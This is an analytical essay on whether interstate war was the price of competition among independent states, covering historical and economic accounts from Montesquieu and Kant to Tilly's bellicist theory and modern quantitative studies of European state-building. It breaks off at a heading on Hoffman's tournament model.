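# Interstate War as the Price of Competition Among Independent States

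## What trade is being claimed between war and competition?

Interstate war is organised armed conflict between independent governments, and it was common in Europe between the fall of Rome and 1945. Many historians and economists also credit Europe's division into rival states with helping to produce governments that could tax and administer, rapid invention and, eventually, modern economic growth. This suggests a trade in which competition among independent states brings long-run gains but also wars between them. A single government over the whole region might stop the wars, but it might also stop the gains. This trade is an old subject in history and political philosophy, and it now also comes up in debates about advanced AI, where some writers discuss a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

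The standard contrast is between Europe and China. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 37 states in Europe in AD 600, 61 in 900 and 114 by 1300. Over the eighteen centuries to 1800, a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years. That is a little over half the time, so "unified China" is a fairly loose shorthand.

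### Four terms

A polity is any self-governing political unit, whatever its size or form. The Republic of Venice was a polity, but a modern city council isn't, because a higher government can overrule it.

Political fragmentation is the division of a region among several polities with no common superior able to command them. In fifteenth-century Italy, for example, Venice, Milan, Florence, Naples and the Pope each ran their own foreign policy. A region with a superior in name only is still fragmented. The Holy Roman Emperor formally stood above the princes of Germany, yet Ko and colleagues note that his empire may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states.

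Interstate war is war between polities, such as Britain against France in 1778. The term excludes civil wars, rebellions and a government's massacres of its own subjects, however many people they kill. It therefore excludes the An Lushan Rebellion, in which a general turned on China's Tang dynasty in 755, but includes the Mongol invasions of China, because the Mongols answered to no Chinese ruler. Ko and colleagues use "interstate" more narrowly, only for wars between settled societies, so their finding that interstate war was more common in Europe than in China leaves out China's wars with steppe nomads.

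In competitive discovery, independent polities try different institutions, policies and techniques, and learn which ones work as they copy each other, lose people to each other or overtake each other. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, Huguenot weavers and watchmakers took their trades to London, Berlin and Geneva. France's neighbours learned something about the value of toleration without having to win a battle.

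### Where the idea came from

Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, traces the argument back at least as far as Montesquieu and David Hume. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that natural barriers divided Europe into medium-sized states that rulers could govern by law, whereas the wide plains of Asia suited huge empires that only a despot could hold together. Hume, in a 1742 essay on the arts and sciences, argued that neighbouring states that trade with one another are also jealous of one another, so no single authority can settle a question of taste or science for all of them. Neither argument requires war, and Hume's requires only that rival states be in contact.

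Edward Gibbon gave an optimistic account of rivalry between states in his 1781 reflections on the fall of the western Roman Empire, eleven years before the French Revolutionary Wars began. He stressed that rival states restrained one another's rulers, because a bad king had to fear his neighbours and feel some shame in front of them. He also separated the effects of peace and war. Rivalry spurred the states' knowledge and industry in peacetime, and limited wars that settled little kept their armies in practice.

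In "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), Immanuel Kant argued that war was indispensable at the stage of culture humanity had reached. He still considered it the greatest evil civilised peoples suffered, and he blamed the endless preparation for the next war more than the fighting. He reasoned that a ruler who fears his neighbours needs a populous and prosperous country, which he can't have without leaving his subjects some freedom. Kant thought China had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy to fear. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* summarises his position as the view that individuals suffer from the conflicts of history while humanity as a whole benefits.

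The Chinese example is weak. Ko and colleagues put the historical average at 2.5 nomadic attacks on China per decade, and cite a count in which China suffered six of the seven major waves of nomadic invasion since the first century AD, against two for Europe. If fear of attack were enough to make rulers liberal, Chinese emperors had plenty of reason to be. Kant could reply that the Qing dynasty faced few dangerous neighbours, which is fair for 1786 but doesn't explain the centuries before. He could also reply that the steppe offered Chinese farmers nowhere better to live. The second reply is good, but it gives up war as the cause, because subjects would then be protected by having a rival state worth moving to.

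Kant's view was less settled than the 1786 essay suggests. Two years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he had argued that competition is good for people who live under a common law. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each competes with its neighbours for air and light. Valdez (2017), in *It's Not about Race*, shows that the same essay expects wars, and the expense of arming for them, to wear governments down until they accept a federation. By 1795, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant was looking for rules to limit war. He still thought that separate neighbouring states made war possible, but he preferred them to a fusion under one overgrown power, and he hoped for a peace that rested on their "equilibrium in liveliest competition". Valdez points out that war still has some indirect value in this later essay, because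 pressure from a hostile neighbour forces a people to organise itself as a state. The sociologist Charles Tilly later built a theory of European government on that idea.

### Engine, by-product or common cause

Fragmentation, war and progress appear together in all these accounts, but the accounts differ on what causes what. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to end war.

War may produce the gains from competition. On this reading, fragmentation leads to war, and rulers who might lose everything set up tax offices and pay for better guns, while rulers who feel safe don't bother. Ending war would then end the gains. Kant's position in 1786 comes close, though he thought war would no longer be needed once human culture was complete.

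War may instead be a by-product of the rivalry that produces the gains. In that case, a treaty system or a federation could end the wars and keep the useful competition, because states can also compete for migrants, merchants and prestige. Kant hoped for this in 1795.

Fragmentation may instead be a common cause of the gains and the wars. Where no superior exists, nobody can ban an idea everywhere or stop two kings from fighting. The gains would then come from the freedom to differ and the wars from the freedom to fight, but it might still be impossible to end the wars and keep the gains. The preface to the 1903 English edition of Kant's *Perpetual Peace* quotes the philosopher D. G. Ritchie as saying that the one way to prevent war between independent nations is "by the nations ceasing to be independent". If Ritchie was right, war is a price in the grim sense that people have to suffer it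 even though it produces none of the gains.

The readings part company over two kinds of region.

| Reading | Divided but peaceful region | Unified region |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Gains fade, probably soonest in taxation and weapons | Gains fade if unity brings peace, but continue if the government keeps fighting serious enemies |
| By-product | Gains continue as long as the states still compete for people, trade and standing | Gains fade even if the government fights constantly on its frontiers, unless rivals inside it, such as provinces or firms, fill the gap |
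| Common cause | Gains continue, but the peace is hard to keep | Wars between states in the region and the gains stop together, and frontier wars don't bring the gains back |

A divided but peaceful region would be the best test of the engine reading, and such regions are hard to find. Western Europe since 1945 is the obvious candidate, though it spent more than forty of those years armed against the Soviet Union and under American protection. A defender of the engine reading can say that fear of war produced the gains throughout. This reply has some merit, since Kant also cared more about the threat of war than the fighting. But it concedes a lot, because if fear is enough, the gains don't require anyone to die.

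Unified regions are easier to find, and the most informative case is an empire with a dangerous enemy. If war drives progress, that empire should strengthen its government and improve its weapons about as quickly as a European kingdom under similar pressure. China on its northern frontier comes close to this case, but Ko and colleagues stress that steppe warfare was lopsided. The nomads had no towns to capture and could always retreat into the grassland, so a Chinese general had less use for siege guns than a French one did. A lack of progress in siege guns would then reflect the type of enemy China faced as much as its unity.

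The by-product and common-cause readings are the hardest to tell apart, because on both of them war adds nothing. They differ over whether independent states can keep a lasting peace, which is a question about bargaining and enforcement that can't be settled by studying the history of invention. Different readings may well hold for different gains. For example, tax offices might have developed because of war, and universities because of peaceful rivalry. The historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that Europe prospered because nothing like Rome ever came back, told Stanford in a 2019 interview that rival groups began to "fight, bargain and compromise" once central control had gone, and only the first of those activities is war.

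### What goes on each side

The costs to count are deaths, military spending, destruction and conquest abroad. Against them stand state capacity, invention, growth and the freedom to leave.

Most of the death toll in the great wars of the preindustrial period came from disease or hunger rather than battle. Ko and colleagues call all the figures highly speculative and useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

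Military spending is a burden even in years without a battle, because a farming society has to feed soldiers who grow nothing. Koyama estimates that Qing China kept 0.5 per cent of its population under arms in 1700 and the Roman Empire 0.6 per cent in AD 100. England and France reached 2 per cent in 1695, Prussia 4 per cent in 1750 and Sweden 8.5 per cent in 1707. At the French rate, Qing China would have fielded three million men instead of 800,000. The gap is real, but these figures overstate it somewhat because they come from years when the European states were at or near their maximum military effort. In 1600 England had 0.45 per cent of its population under arms, a smaller share than either empire.

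Military spending also leads to more war deaths. Kant described an arms race in which each state tries to outnumber the next without limit, until staying armed becomes more oppressive than a short war and the armies themselves become a reason to attack. He was equally worried about war debt, which lets a government fight now and leave later taxpayers to pay. He also observed that citizens do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property and repair the damage, while a monarch who owns the state gives up none of his hunts or feasts.

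An account of the harm done by European rivalry should include conquest overseas, which is easy to leave out because the victims lived elsewhere. Valdez follows the Anglo-French war of 1775–1783 into the Caribbean, India and West Africa, where France took the slave-trading posts of Saint Louis and Fort James and Britain took Gorée. Kant observed that the sugar islands, the site of what he called the cruellest slavery, served to train sailors for Europe's wars. A united Europe might also have conquered overseas, as Rome conquered its neighbours, so the account should include only the extra conquest that rivalry caused. Nobody can measure that amount precisely, but it was surely not zero.

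One claimed gain from competition is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Researchers mostly measure one part of it, fiscal capacity, which is the ability to raise taxes. If a king raises more tax only to field a larger army, counting the tax as a gain treats a cost of war as a benefit. State capacity should count as a gain only for the other things it pays for, such as courts or famine relief.

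Growth isn't clearly an advantage of fragmentation either. In Ko and colleagues' model, unity spared China "wasteful interstate competition", taxes were lower, and the population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime, but a shock could bring down the whole system at once. So the case for fragmentation has to rest more on sustained growth and invention than on how people lived in a typical good century.

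The freedom to leave helps even people who stay at home, because a ruler who can lose subjects has a reason to treat them decently. But people can leave only if somewhere else will let them in. The Africans whom European ships carried to the sugar islands got no benefit from this freedom.

### Compared with what?

A region under one government can't have interstate war inside it, because it contains only one state. Ritchie's remark is true for the same reason. But we can't infer from this how many people get killed. The government can still face rebellion and civil war, it can massacre its subjects, and outsiders can invade. Someone who compares Europe's wars with perfect peace blames fragmentation for all of Europe's violence, when fragmentation is responsible only for the violence beyond what a unified Europe would have suffered.

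The correction could be large. Ko and colleagues find that before 1750, five wars in China had estimated death tolls above five million, compared with two in Europe. War was endemic in Europe but rarely brought down a whole society, and only the Thirty Years War matched the worst Chinese wars. These deaths can't all be attributed to unity, though. Outside invaders did some of the killing, and China was itself split between several states when the Mongols arrived.

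The comparison also depends on the length of the period. Suppose a divided region loses one million people to war every century, while a unified one loses nobody for two centuries and then three million when the empire collapses in the third. The unified region has two million fewer deaths after two hundred years, but the totals are equal after three hundred.

Unity has usually come from conquest, so the wars that created it belong in the comparison as well. Koyama, drawing on Scheidel, reports that Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years between 410 and 101 BCE. It isn't obvious whether to attribute those wars to competition or to unity, because Rome fought them as one independent state among many and gained an empire from them.

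## Did war build strong states?

If war produced anything good, it was most likely government. In 1500 most European rulers had modest tax revenues, relied on hired soldiers and employed hardly any professional officials. By 1800 several of them could tax, borrow and recruit on a scale that no medieval king had managed. Bellicist theory holds that preparing for and fighting wars drove this growth. The sociologist Charles Tilly coined its best-known slogan in 1975, "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985) later compared European rulers to gangsters.

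### The protection racket

Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people for reducing it. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop is the victim of a racket, while one who pays a guard to keep the gang out is buying a service. Governments have often behaved like racketeers. A king who picks a fight with his neighbour and then taxes his subjects to defend them against the neighbour's army is charging for protection against a danger he helped to create.

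The economic historian Frederic Lane worked out the arithmetic of the racket. Suppose a prince needs 50 million pounds a year to hold off foreign enemies and keep his own subjects in line, but collects 75 million in taxes. The extra 25 million is tribute, a monopoly profit on violence. A merchant who lives under this prince may still benefit. If his share of the taxes is 10 pounds, and his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access to world markets, he has a 5-pound advantage. How many subjects gain in this way depends on who controls the government. A selfish king collects as much tribute as he can and doesn't care whether his merchants prosper, whereas citizens who controlled their government would want cheap protection and no tribute. Tilly adopted most of this scheme, but he objected to calling taxpayers customers, since they face punishment if they refuse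 to pay.

Some people misread the theory as praise of war. Tilly called the men who built Europe's states "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs", and he thought they built them unintentionally. They wanted to beat their rivals and enjoy the results, and the tax offices were a by-product. He wrote the essay partly because he worried about the armies of poor countries in his own day. He admitted that it offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best to read it as a proposed mechanism that other people would have to test.

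### From war to tax offices

The mechanism has four parts. War making removes or neutralises a ruler's rivals outside his territory, and state making, in Tilly's narrow sense, does the same to his rivals inside it. Protection deals with the enemies of the ruler's supporters. Extraction collects the men, food and money that the other three require.

A lord who won control of a large territory had to feed and pay his army, so he took what he needed from the people who lived there. But local nobles were already taxing the same peasants, and they had castles and armed men of their own. No king could go to war without these nobles, and any of them might join the other side, so a ruler who wanted a reliable income had to disarm them or buy them off. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' private bands of soldiers and pulled down their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu started demolishing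 the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, but it took another half-century for the crown to gain a monopoly of force. Collecting the money then required clerks, account books, courts and police, which stayed in place after the war and made the next one easier to pay for.

Taxes came in slowly and soldiers had to be paid promptly, so rulers borrowed. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5 per cent, for his war against the Emperor Charles V. The French crown owed 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by the death of Louis XIV in 1715, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Kings who relied on credit had a reason to want rich merchants in their realms, and Tilly thinks this is how rulers came to take a lasting interest in commerce. War also raised taxes. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic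 Wars, and after a big war peacetime taxes generally stayed above their prewar level.

In the last step of this account, ordinary people resisted taxes and military recruitment, and where they resisted hard enough, their rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. On this view, Europe's limits on government are partly concessions that kings made in exchange for war money. But a king at war would have conceded nothing to docile subjects, so the people who resisted deserve at least as much of the credit as the war does.

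Tilly thought the size of a government depended on how hard its wars were to pay for, so even his essay doesn't support the simple rule that more war produces a larger state. Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an enormous bureaucracy. England could tax trade at its ports and managed with a fairly small staff. Holland collected high taxes with an even smaller one. A large bureaucracy may therefore be a sign that a ruler found it hard to raise money, and is not the same as state capacity.

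He developed these differences further in his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) summarises the argument as being that rulers combined capital and coercion in different proportions. Prussia and Russia had few rich towns to borrow from, so their rulers relied on force. In trading states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, merchants had the money and a large say in how the government used it. France had plenty of both capital and coercion, and Tilly called its path "capitalized coercion". All these routes eventually led to the national state, because it could support the biggest armies, but the change took a long time. Even in France, the crown governed mostly through local notables until the Revolution, after which central officials dealt directly with ordinary people everywhere.

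### Why war can weaken a state

Medieval Europe is an awkward case for the theory, because its rulers fought one another for centuries without building much of a state. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) argues that this was because money did not yet win battles. Feudal soldiers fought because they owed service. After 1500, rulers increasingly needed cannon, drilled standing armies and a new kind of fortress with thick earthen ramparts, all of which cost money.

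In the model, two rulers each decide how much of their country to bring under central taxation. Centralising means fighting or bribing the local nobles who would lose their own tax income. Each ruler starts with the nobles who resist least, so every further step costs more than the last. Securing a yearly revenue of R costs him cR², where c is larger in a more divided country. He then collects R in each of two years. Without war, he maximises 2R − cR² by choosing R = 1/c.

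Now suppose war breaks out with probability θ. It uses up both rulers' revenue in the first year, and in the second year the winner takes the revenue of both countries. The chance of winning depends on each side's revenue and on λ, which measures how much money matters in battle. If the armies are the same size, a ruler's odds of winning equal the ratio of his revenue to his enemy's, raised to the power λ. So a ruler with twice his enemy's revenue has even odds when λ is 0, 2 to 1 when λ is 1, and 8 to 1 when λ is 3.

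Take two identical rulers who both know that war is coming. In peacetime an extra coin of yearly revenue would have been worth two coins, one for each year. In wartime the army swallows the first coin and the enemy has an even chance of getting the second, so the extra revenue is worth only half a coin. It does also make the ruler a little more likely to win everything, and in this model that is worth λ/2 coins. War therefore makes him want a stronger state only if ½ + λ/2 is greater than 2, which means that λ has to be greater than 3. For any probability of war, the two identical rulers each choose

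R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)].

If war is certain and money makes no difference in battle, each ruler raises a quarter of what he would raise in peace. If λ is 1, he raises half. This is the opposite of the usual story. When money can't help him win, a ruler has less reason to fill a treasury that his neighbour may well seize.

Gennaioli and Voth can prove that this balance exists only for values of λ up to 1. To study wars in which money matters more, they use a simpler version in which the chance of winning rises in a straight line with revenue. In this version too, when money matters little, war makes both rulers build less than they would in peace. At somewhat higher values of λ, the ruler of the cohesive country builds more than in peace while the ruler of the divided country builds less. At very high values, both build more. But if the divided country is also much worse at fighting,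 its ruler raises less and less revenue as money becomes more important. Building would mean expensive fights with his own nobles for something his neighbour will probably take, so he sensibly gives up and his country falls further behind.

The importance of money in winning wars also affects who starts them. If money matters little, poorer rulers have the most to gain by attacking, because a rich neighbour is a good prize and his wealth doesn't protect him. Rich rulers attack poor ones when money matters a lot.

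The model probably understates how well divided countries respond to war, because it assumes that local nobles resist the crown as much in wartime as in peacetime. An invasion sometimes persuades quarrelling elites to contribute money and fight together, and Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge that they leave this out.

### What the battles and tax records show

European states diverged in how much tax they raised. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per person divided by the daily wage of an urban worker. Between 1500 and 1780, it rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5 in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5 per cent of it in 1780, by which time Poland's neighbours had begun to partition it. Poland and the Ottoman Empire fought many wars in those three centuries, so a lack of war can't explain why they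 fell behind.

To find out when money began to matter in battle, the two economists collected the results of 374 battles in Europe between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, though some battles were draws, and a bigger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650, the richer side won more often than its opponent, and was up to three times as likely to win when its lead in revenue was largest.

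This picture is suggestive, but the statistics behind it are weaker than one would expect from the figure of 374. The regressions that compare the two periods use 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from after it. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 in the first group and 0.62 in the second, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. The data show fairly well that money helped after 1650. The claim that it helped much less before then still rests partly on the judgment of military historians, who have good independent reasons for it.

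The tax records fit the idea that divided states dropped out of the competition. Gennaioli and Voth count a country as divided if it is large, ethnically mixed and made up of many territories that were separate states in 1300. Among cohesive countries, tax pressure never fell from one half-century to the next before 1650, and it fell in an eighth of cases afterwards. Among divided countries, it fell in an eighth of cases before 1650 and a third afterwards. Before 1650, countries whose neighbours fought a lot fell behind in raising revenue, whether or not they were cohesive. After 1650, the cohesive ones pulled slightly ahead of the average, while the divided ones still lagged. These results come from a few dozen observations, each covering one country over fifty years, and Gennaioli and Voth present them as a check on whether the correlations fit their theory, without claiming to have proved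 the cause.

Domestic politics could also determine how war affected a country's taxes. *Paying for War and Building States* compares England and France, which fought each other repeatedly between 1688 and 1789. England overhauled its taxes in that period, while France kept its outdated ones. The article's explanation is that a government whose backers have lent it money has to find taxes to pay them, while one whose backers are mostly debtors can neglect the problem. Similarly, *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) argues that war, in combination with the economy and the political regime, explains why centralised revenues rose in some European states but stagnated or even declined in others.

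### Kings who had to ask for money

Recent work adds that whether war strengthened a state depended on its constitution. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025), in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe’s Military Revolution*, point out that medieval European monarchies split the power to tax from the power to spend. The king needed parliament's consent for the extra taxes that paid for a war, but he could then spend the money however he liked, and parliament had no right to inspect the accounts. Members of parliament were reluctant to grant much, because the king could spend a tax meant for coastal defence on pursuing a claim to another ruler's throne. Kings could tolerate this gridlock while feudal service supplied most of the army, but not once winning battles depended on cash.

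Either the king or the parliament could end this division by taking over both powers. Cox and colleagues trace what happened in 101 territories of nine western European monarchies. Most of these monarchies were collections of provinces with separate parliaments, so Philip II of Spain had to ask for money separately in Castile, Aragon, Flanders and many other places. In 1500 king and parliament held one power each in every territory. By 1789 the crown had taken both powers in more than half of the territories, parliaments had taken both in a tenth, and the rest, mainly on the edges of each monarchy, still divided them. The crown usually won because a king could act alone and take on his provinces one at a time, whereas the defenders of a parliament had to organise first.

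War seems to have encouraged attempts to cut parliaments' tax powers. Each of a king's territories was 3.6 percentage points more likely to see such an attempt in a given year if he had been at war for the whole previous decade than if he had been at peace throughout. If this difference held for ten years, it would add up to nearly a three-in-ten chance. The comparison allows for fixed differences between territories and for changes that affected all of Europe at once. But it counts attempts at reform, some of which only provoked a tax rebellion, and doesn't measure how much revenue the reforms brought in.

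The Ottoman case helps show why the old constitution mattered. The sultan controlled both taxing and spending, and he fought expensive wars against European enemies throughout the period. War enlarged his empire and his fortresses, but nobody had a reason to redesign how he raised and spent money, because there was no gridlock to break. Gennaioli and Voth would say instead that his empire was too divided to tax well. One empire is not enough evidence to decide which explanation is right, and both may be.

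If Cox and colleagues are right, Europe's wars built states in combination with parliaments that already existed. That weakens the idea that war builds states wherever it occurs. It also means that explaining European government requires explaining the parliaments first. Wars after 1500 can't have created them, because they had been meeting since before 1250.

### Outside Europe

Latin America is the best-known test of bellicist theory. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, in *Blood and Debt* (2002), argued that the wars of the nineteenth century left the region's governments with deaths and debt instead of stronger states. These governments fought fewer and more limited wars than Europeans did, and they paid for them with customs duties, foreign loans and the printing press. Hardly any of them built an office that could tax landowners. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that it predicts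 weak states in a region with few big wars. But the wars that did take place are harder for the theory to explain, because they didn't produce tax offices either. Centeno thought that a government needs some administrative core before a war can strengthen it.

War's effect on a state also depends on whether the state wins. In 1870 Paraguay lost a war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay that killed a huge part of its population and wrecked its government. No one would expect such a war to strengthen the loser's state. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* makes victory and defeat central to the theory. It argues that a defeated state can be rebuilt only when a new external threat appears, and that present-day wars have contradictory effects because both winners and losers survive them. In early modern Europe, a losing state might cease to exist. Historians who study only the surviving states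 will therefore overestimate how much war strengthened states.

Foreign loans explain part of the Latin American pattern, and they mattered well beyond the region. In work published in 2019, the political scientist Didac Queralt compared wars around the world since 1816 that governments funded with taxes to those they funded with foreign credit. A government that taxes its people for a war learns to assess wealth and catch evaders, and may have to share power in return. It can avoid all this if it borrows abroad, defaults and then settles by signing over a railway or a mine. The growth of international lending in the nineteenth century therefore weakened the link between war and state building. War debt could still strengthen a state if the ruler eventually had to raise the money at home, as happened in England and France, which both borrowed heavily.

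In much of Africa, rulers didn't need to defend their borders. Jeffrey Herbst argued in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that land was plentiful and people were scattered in most of precolonial Africa, so distant territory was expensive to govern and there was little reason to conquer it. After independence, other governments and international organisations upheld the colonial borders. A president could lose control of half the country and his government would still keep its seat at the United Nations. Many presidents therefore survived without taxing and organising the countryside.

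Tilly had already described a worse version of the same problem. A superpower often supplied new states with weapons and training and guaranteed their borders, so their generals never had to bargain with taxpayers. Their armies became stronger than every other organisation in the country and answered to none of them. In Europe, rulers' need for their subjects' money had kept armies in check, but foreign aid removed that need in the new states.

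The African and Latin American evidence doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of war, because these regions differ from Europe in climate, colonial history and much else besides the kind of wars they fought. But both sets of cases indicate that war gives rulers a reason to build a state only when they have no easier way to survive it.

### Did anything else build Europe's states?

Some scholars doubt that war was the main cause even in Europe. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argued in a 1994 book, *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, that kingdoms also competed with other kinds of institutions, such as the Hanse, a league of German trading towns. Much of this competition took place without battles. Kingdoms outlasted the leagues partly because a king could standardise coins and weights, stop towns from shirking their share of the costs, and make reliable agreements with foreigners.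 Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* also describes research on how trade and capitalism changed the state's institutions. According to Cederman and colleagues, Spruyt accepts that war contributed but thinks that Tilly made the process too Darwinian, because weak states often survived by finding allies and striking bargains.

Bellicists can answer, correctly, that small states looked for allies because they feared attack. But if both alliances and conquests count as evidence for the theory, it's hard to say what would count against it. It would be more useful to check whether the states that fought more also grew more.

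Scott Abramson, another political scientist, mapped Europe's states from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state got smaller. Larger states were also more likely to disappear than smaller ones. He attributed the survival of so many small states to fertile soil and growing towns, which could make even a tiny territory rich enough to govern itself. If war had been eliminating small, weak states, the typical state should have grown larger by 1790.

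In reply, Cederman and colleagues combined his maps with a list of 346 interstate wars between 1490 and 1790. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but a simple count gives a German abbey as much weight as Russia. So they measured concentration by squaring each state's share of the total area and adding the results. This sum equals the chance that two randomly chosen points on the map lie in the same state, and it rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790.

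A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. If one of ten equal-sized states seizes half the land of each of the other nine, there are still ten states and the typical one is half as big as before, but the measure of concentration more than triples, from 0.1 to about 0.33. Something like this happened in Europe, where a handful of great powers grew while many small states survived alongside them.

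Much of those great powers' expansion came through war. Prussia and Russia owed most of their gains to it. The Habsburgs started with lucrative marriages and then took a great deal of land from the Ottomans by force. France is a partial exception, since it gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war. Across all the states, large ones expanded faster in wartime than in peacetime, and those that had already won territory in war tended to win more.

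This is decent evidence that war enlarged the great powers, but it has weaknesses. The pattern in which victories lead to more victories disappears when Cederman and colleagues compare each state only with itself at other times. Prussia, for example, may have been good at war throughout, and its earlier conquests may have had little to do with later ones. The results for losses of territory are weaker still, and war by itself is only weakly linked to a state's disappearance. Historians who prefer a dynastic explanation can also point out that the number of ruling dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610, as new inheritance rules kept family lands together.

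A bigger problem with using this result to argue that war built strong states is that a state can gain land without gaining capacity. In Gennaioli and Voth's data, no large state raised high revenue per person, and large area is one of their signs of a divided country. Conquest can give a ruler more subjects who don't want to pay him taxes. Spain's kings taxed Castile heavily, but their attempts to extend those taxes to other provinces mostly encouraged the provinces to break away. Prussia, by contrast, more than doubled Silesia's taxes after seizing it in 1740, by sending in salaried officials and suppressing the local assembly. So conquest could build capacity, but only if the conqueror already had enough to absorb the new province.

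A rival explanation credits the Catholic Church. Anna Grzymala-Busse argues in *Sacred Foundations* (2023) that medieval kings learned to govern by copying the Church, which had courts, trained clerks, written records and regular taxes long before they did. *New Perspectives on State Formation*, a review essay, sets her book beside one by Jørgen Møller and Jonathan Doucette, who also trace the balance between rulers and powerful groups in society to the Church. Both books place the foundations of the modern state in the Middle Ages. In the familiar account, which *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* restates and then challenges, administrations, fiscal offices and parliaments arose in the early modern period in response to the costs of war.

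Scholars who credit the Church are probably right about courts and assemblies, given how early those appeared. Their explanation works less well for later developments. England and Poland both belonged to the medieval Church, so the Church alone can't explain why England's taxes per head rose tenfold while Poland fell so far behind. War and money are better candidates. The two accounts conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest, because rulers under the pressure of war could build on the trained clerks and working parliaments they had inherited.

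### When war built states, and for whom

War appears to have increased fiscal capacity in Europe after about 1650, but only under three conditions. Money had to be able to win battles, the country had to be cohesive enough for its ruler to tax it without ruinous internal conflict, and the ruler had to raise the money from his own people rather than from foreign lenders or patrons. Winning also helped. Medieval Europe did not meet the first condition, Poland the second, or much of nineteenth-century Latin America the third. Most wars in history probably lacked at least one of the three. Historians still argue over China's Warring States, where frequent war before 221 BC ended in unification.

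This partly supports the engine reading, on which war itself produces the gains of competition, but it covers only taxation, not government in general. It also leaves open how much fighting is needed to produce those gains. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, rulers do all their state building before the war, because they expect it. The war itself only destroys revenue and transfers the rest to the winner. In principle, then, a threat of war that was never carried out would have built the same states with much less destruction. But a ruler who had never seen his neighbours attack anyone would sooner or later stop believing the threat and stop building up the state to meet it.

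It's also doubtful how much the subjects gained. Most of the money went to the armed forces, often 80 per cent of government spending or more. If that figure held for England in 1780, the remaining fifth would have come to about three days' wages per person, still twice the whole tax burden of 1500. So the government could have spent more than before on courts, roads and the poor, if it chose to and didn't need the money for interest on old war debts. Central taxation could also replace many local tolls. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, this benefits the whole economy, because trade collapses when nobles each tax it separately.

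Whether people had any say over the new power depended on who won the struggle over taxes, the crown or parliament. Cox and colleagues find that the crown won about five times as often. Those kings usually had to give provincial assemblies or towns some control over spending in exchange for war money, so absolutism was more limited in practice than the name suggests. But Tilly's bargain, in which rulers get taxes and subjects get rights, describes England and the Netherlands much better than most of the continent.

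In Germany, war seems to have destroyed such bargains and built state capacity and autocracy together. *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy* (Bosshart and Weigand, 2025) follows 2,230 towns in 478 small states from 1500 to 1789 and compares those that troops passed through during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) with the rest. In the towns on the armies' routes, the regional parliament was 67 per cent more likely to be abolished. Direct taxation by the ruler rose by nearly 90 per cent of its usual level, and the number of soldiers the town supplied doubled.

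Armies didn't choose their routes at random, which could bias the comparison, since a rich or strategic town might have lost its parliament anyway. Bosshart and Weigand therefore used secret military letters to reconstruct 307 troop movements that commanders considered but never carried out. They also identified towns that happened to lie near the quickest route between two fortresses. The results held up. The study is still a working paper, but its design is unusually careful for a question of this kind.

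Soldiers who plundered a town left nothing for the next army, so rulers had reason to organise regular payments to the troops on their own side, and many towns were probably better off for it at the time. The effects are strongest where the soldiers and the local ruler were allies, which suggests that organising payments strengthened rulers more than destruction did. After 1648 the rulers kept the taxes and the soldiers. They paid for flattering portraits of themselves, put pressure on the town councils and gave the local nobles jobs as officers. At the end of the nineteenth century the towns on the old troop routes still had more soldiers, lower life expectancy and fewer state hospitals than other towns. This last comparison deserves less confidence than the rest because it looks at a single moment more than two centuries later, and many other things could have affected the towns in between.

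Some towns did keep their parliaments. The Holy Roman Empire had a high court where subjects could sue their own prince. The court had no force to carry out its judgments, but even powerful princes hesitated to ignore them. Bosshart and Weigand find that where subjects had experience of suing their rulers before the war, towns were no more likely to lose their parliaments when troops passed through.

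## Did war drive invention, or did rivalry do it without war?

Guns are the best case for the idea that war drives invention. Gunpowder originated in China and armies all over Eurasia knew how to use it, yet by the 1700s Europeans had taken the technology further than anyone else. Historians usually attribute this to competition between Europe's states. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that competition alone can't explain it, because other parts of Eurasia also had rival states. He built a model to work out which rivalries improve weapons.

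### The tournament model

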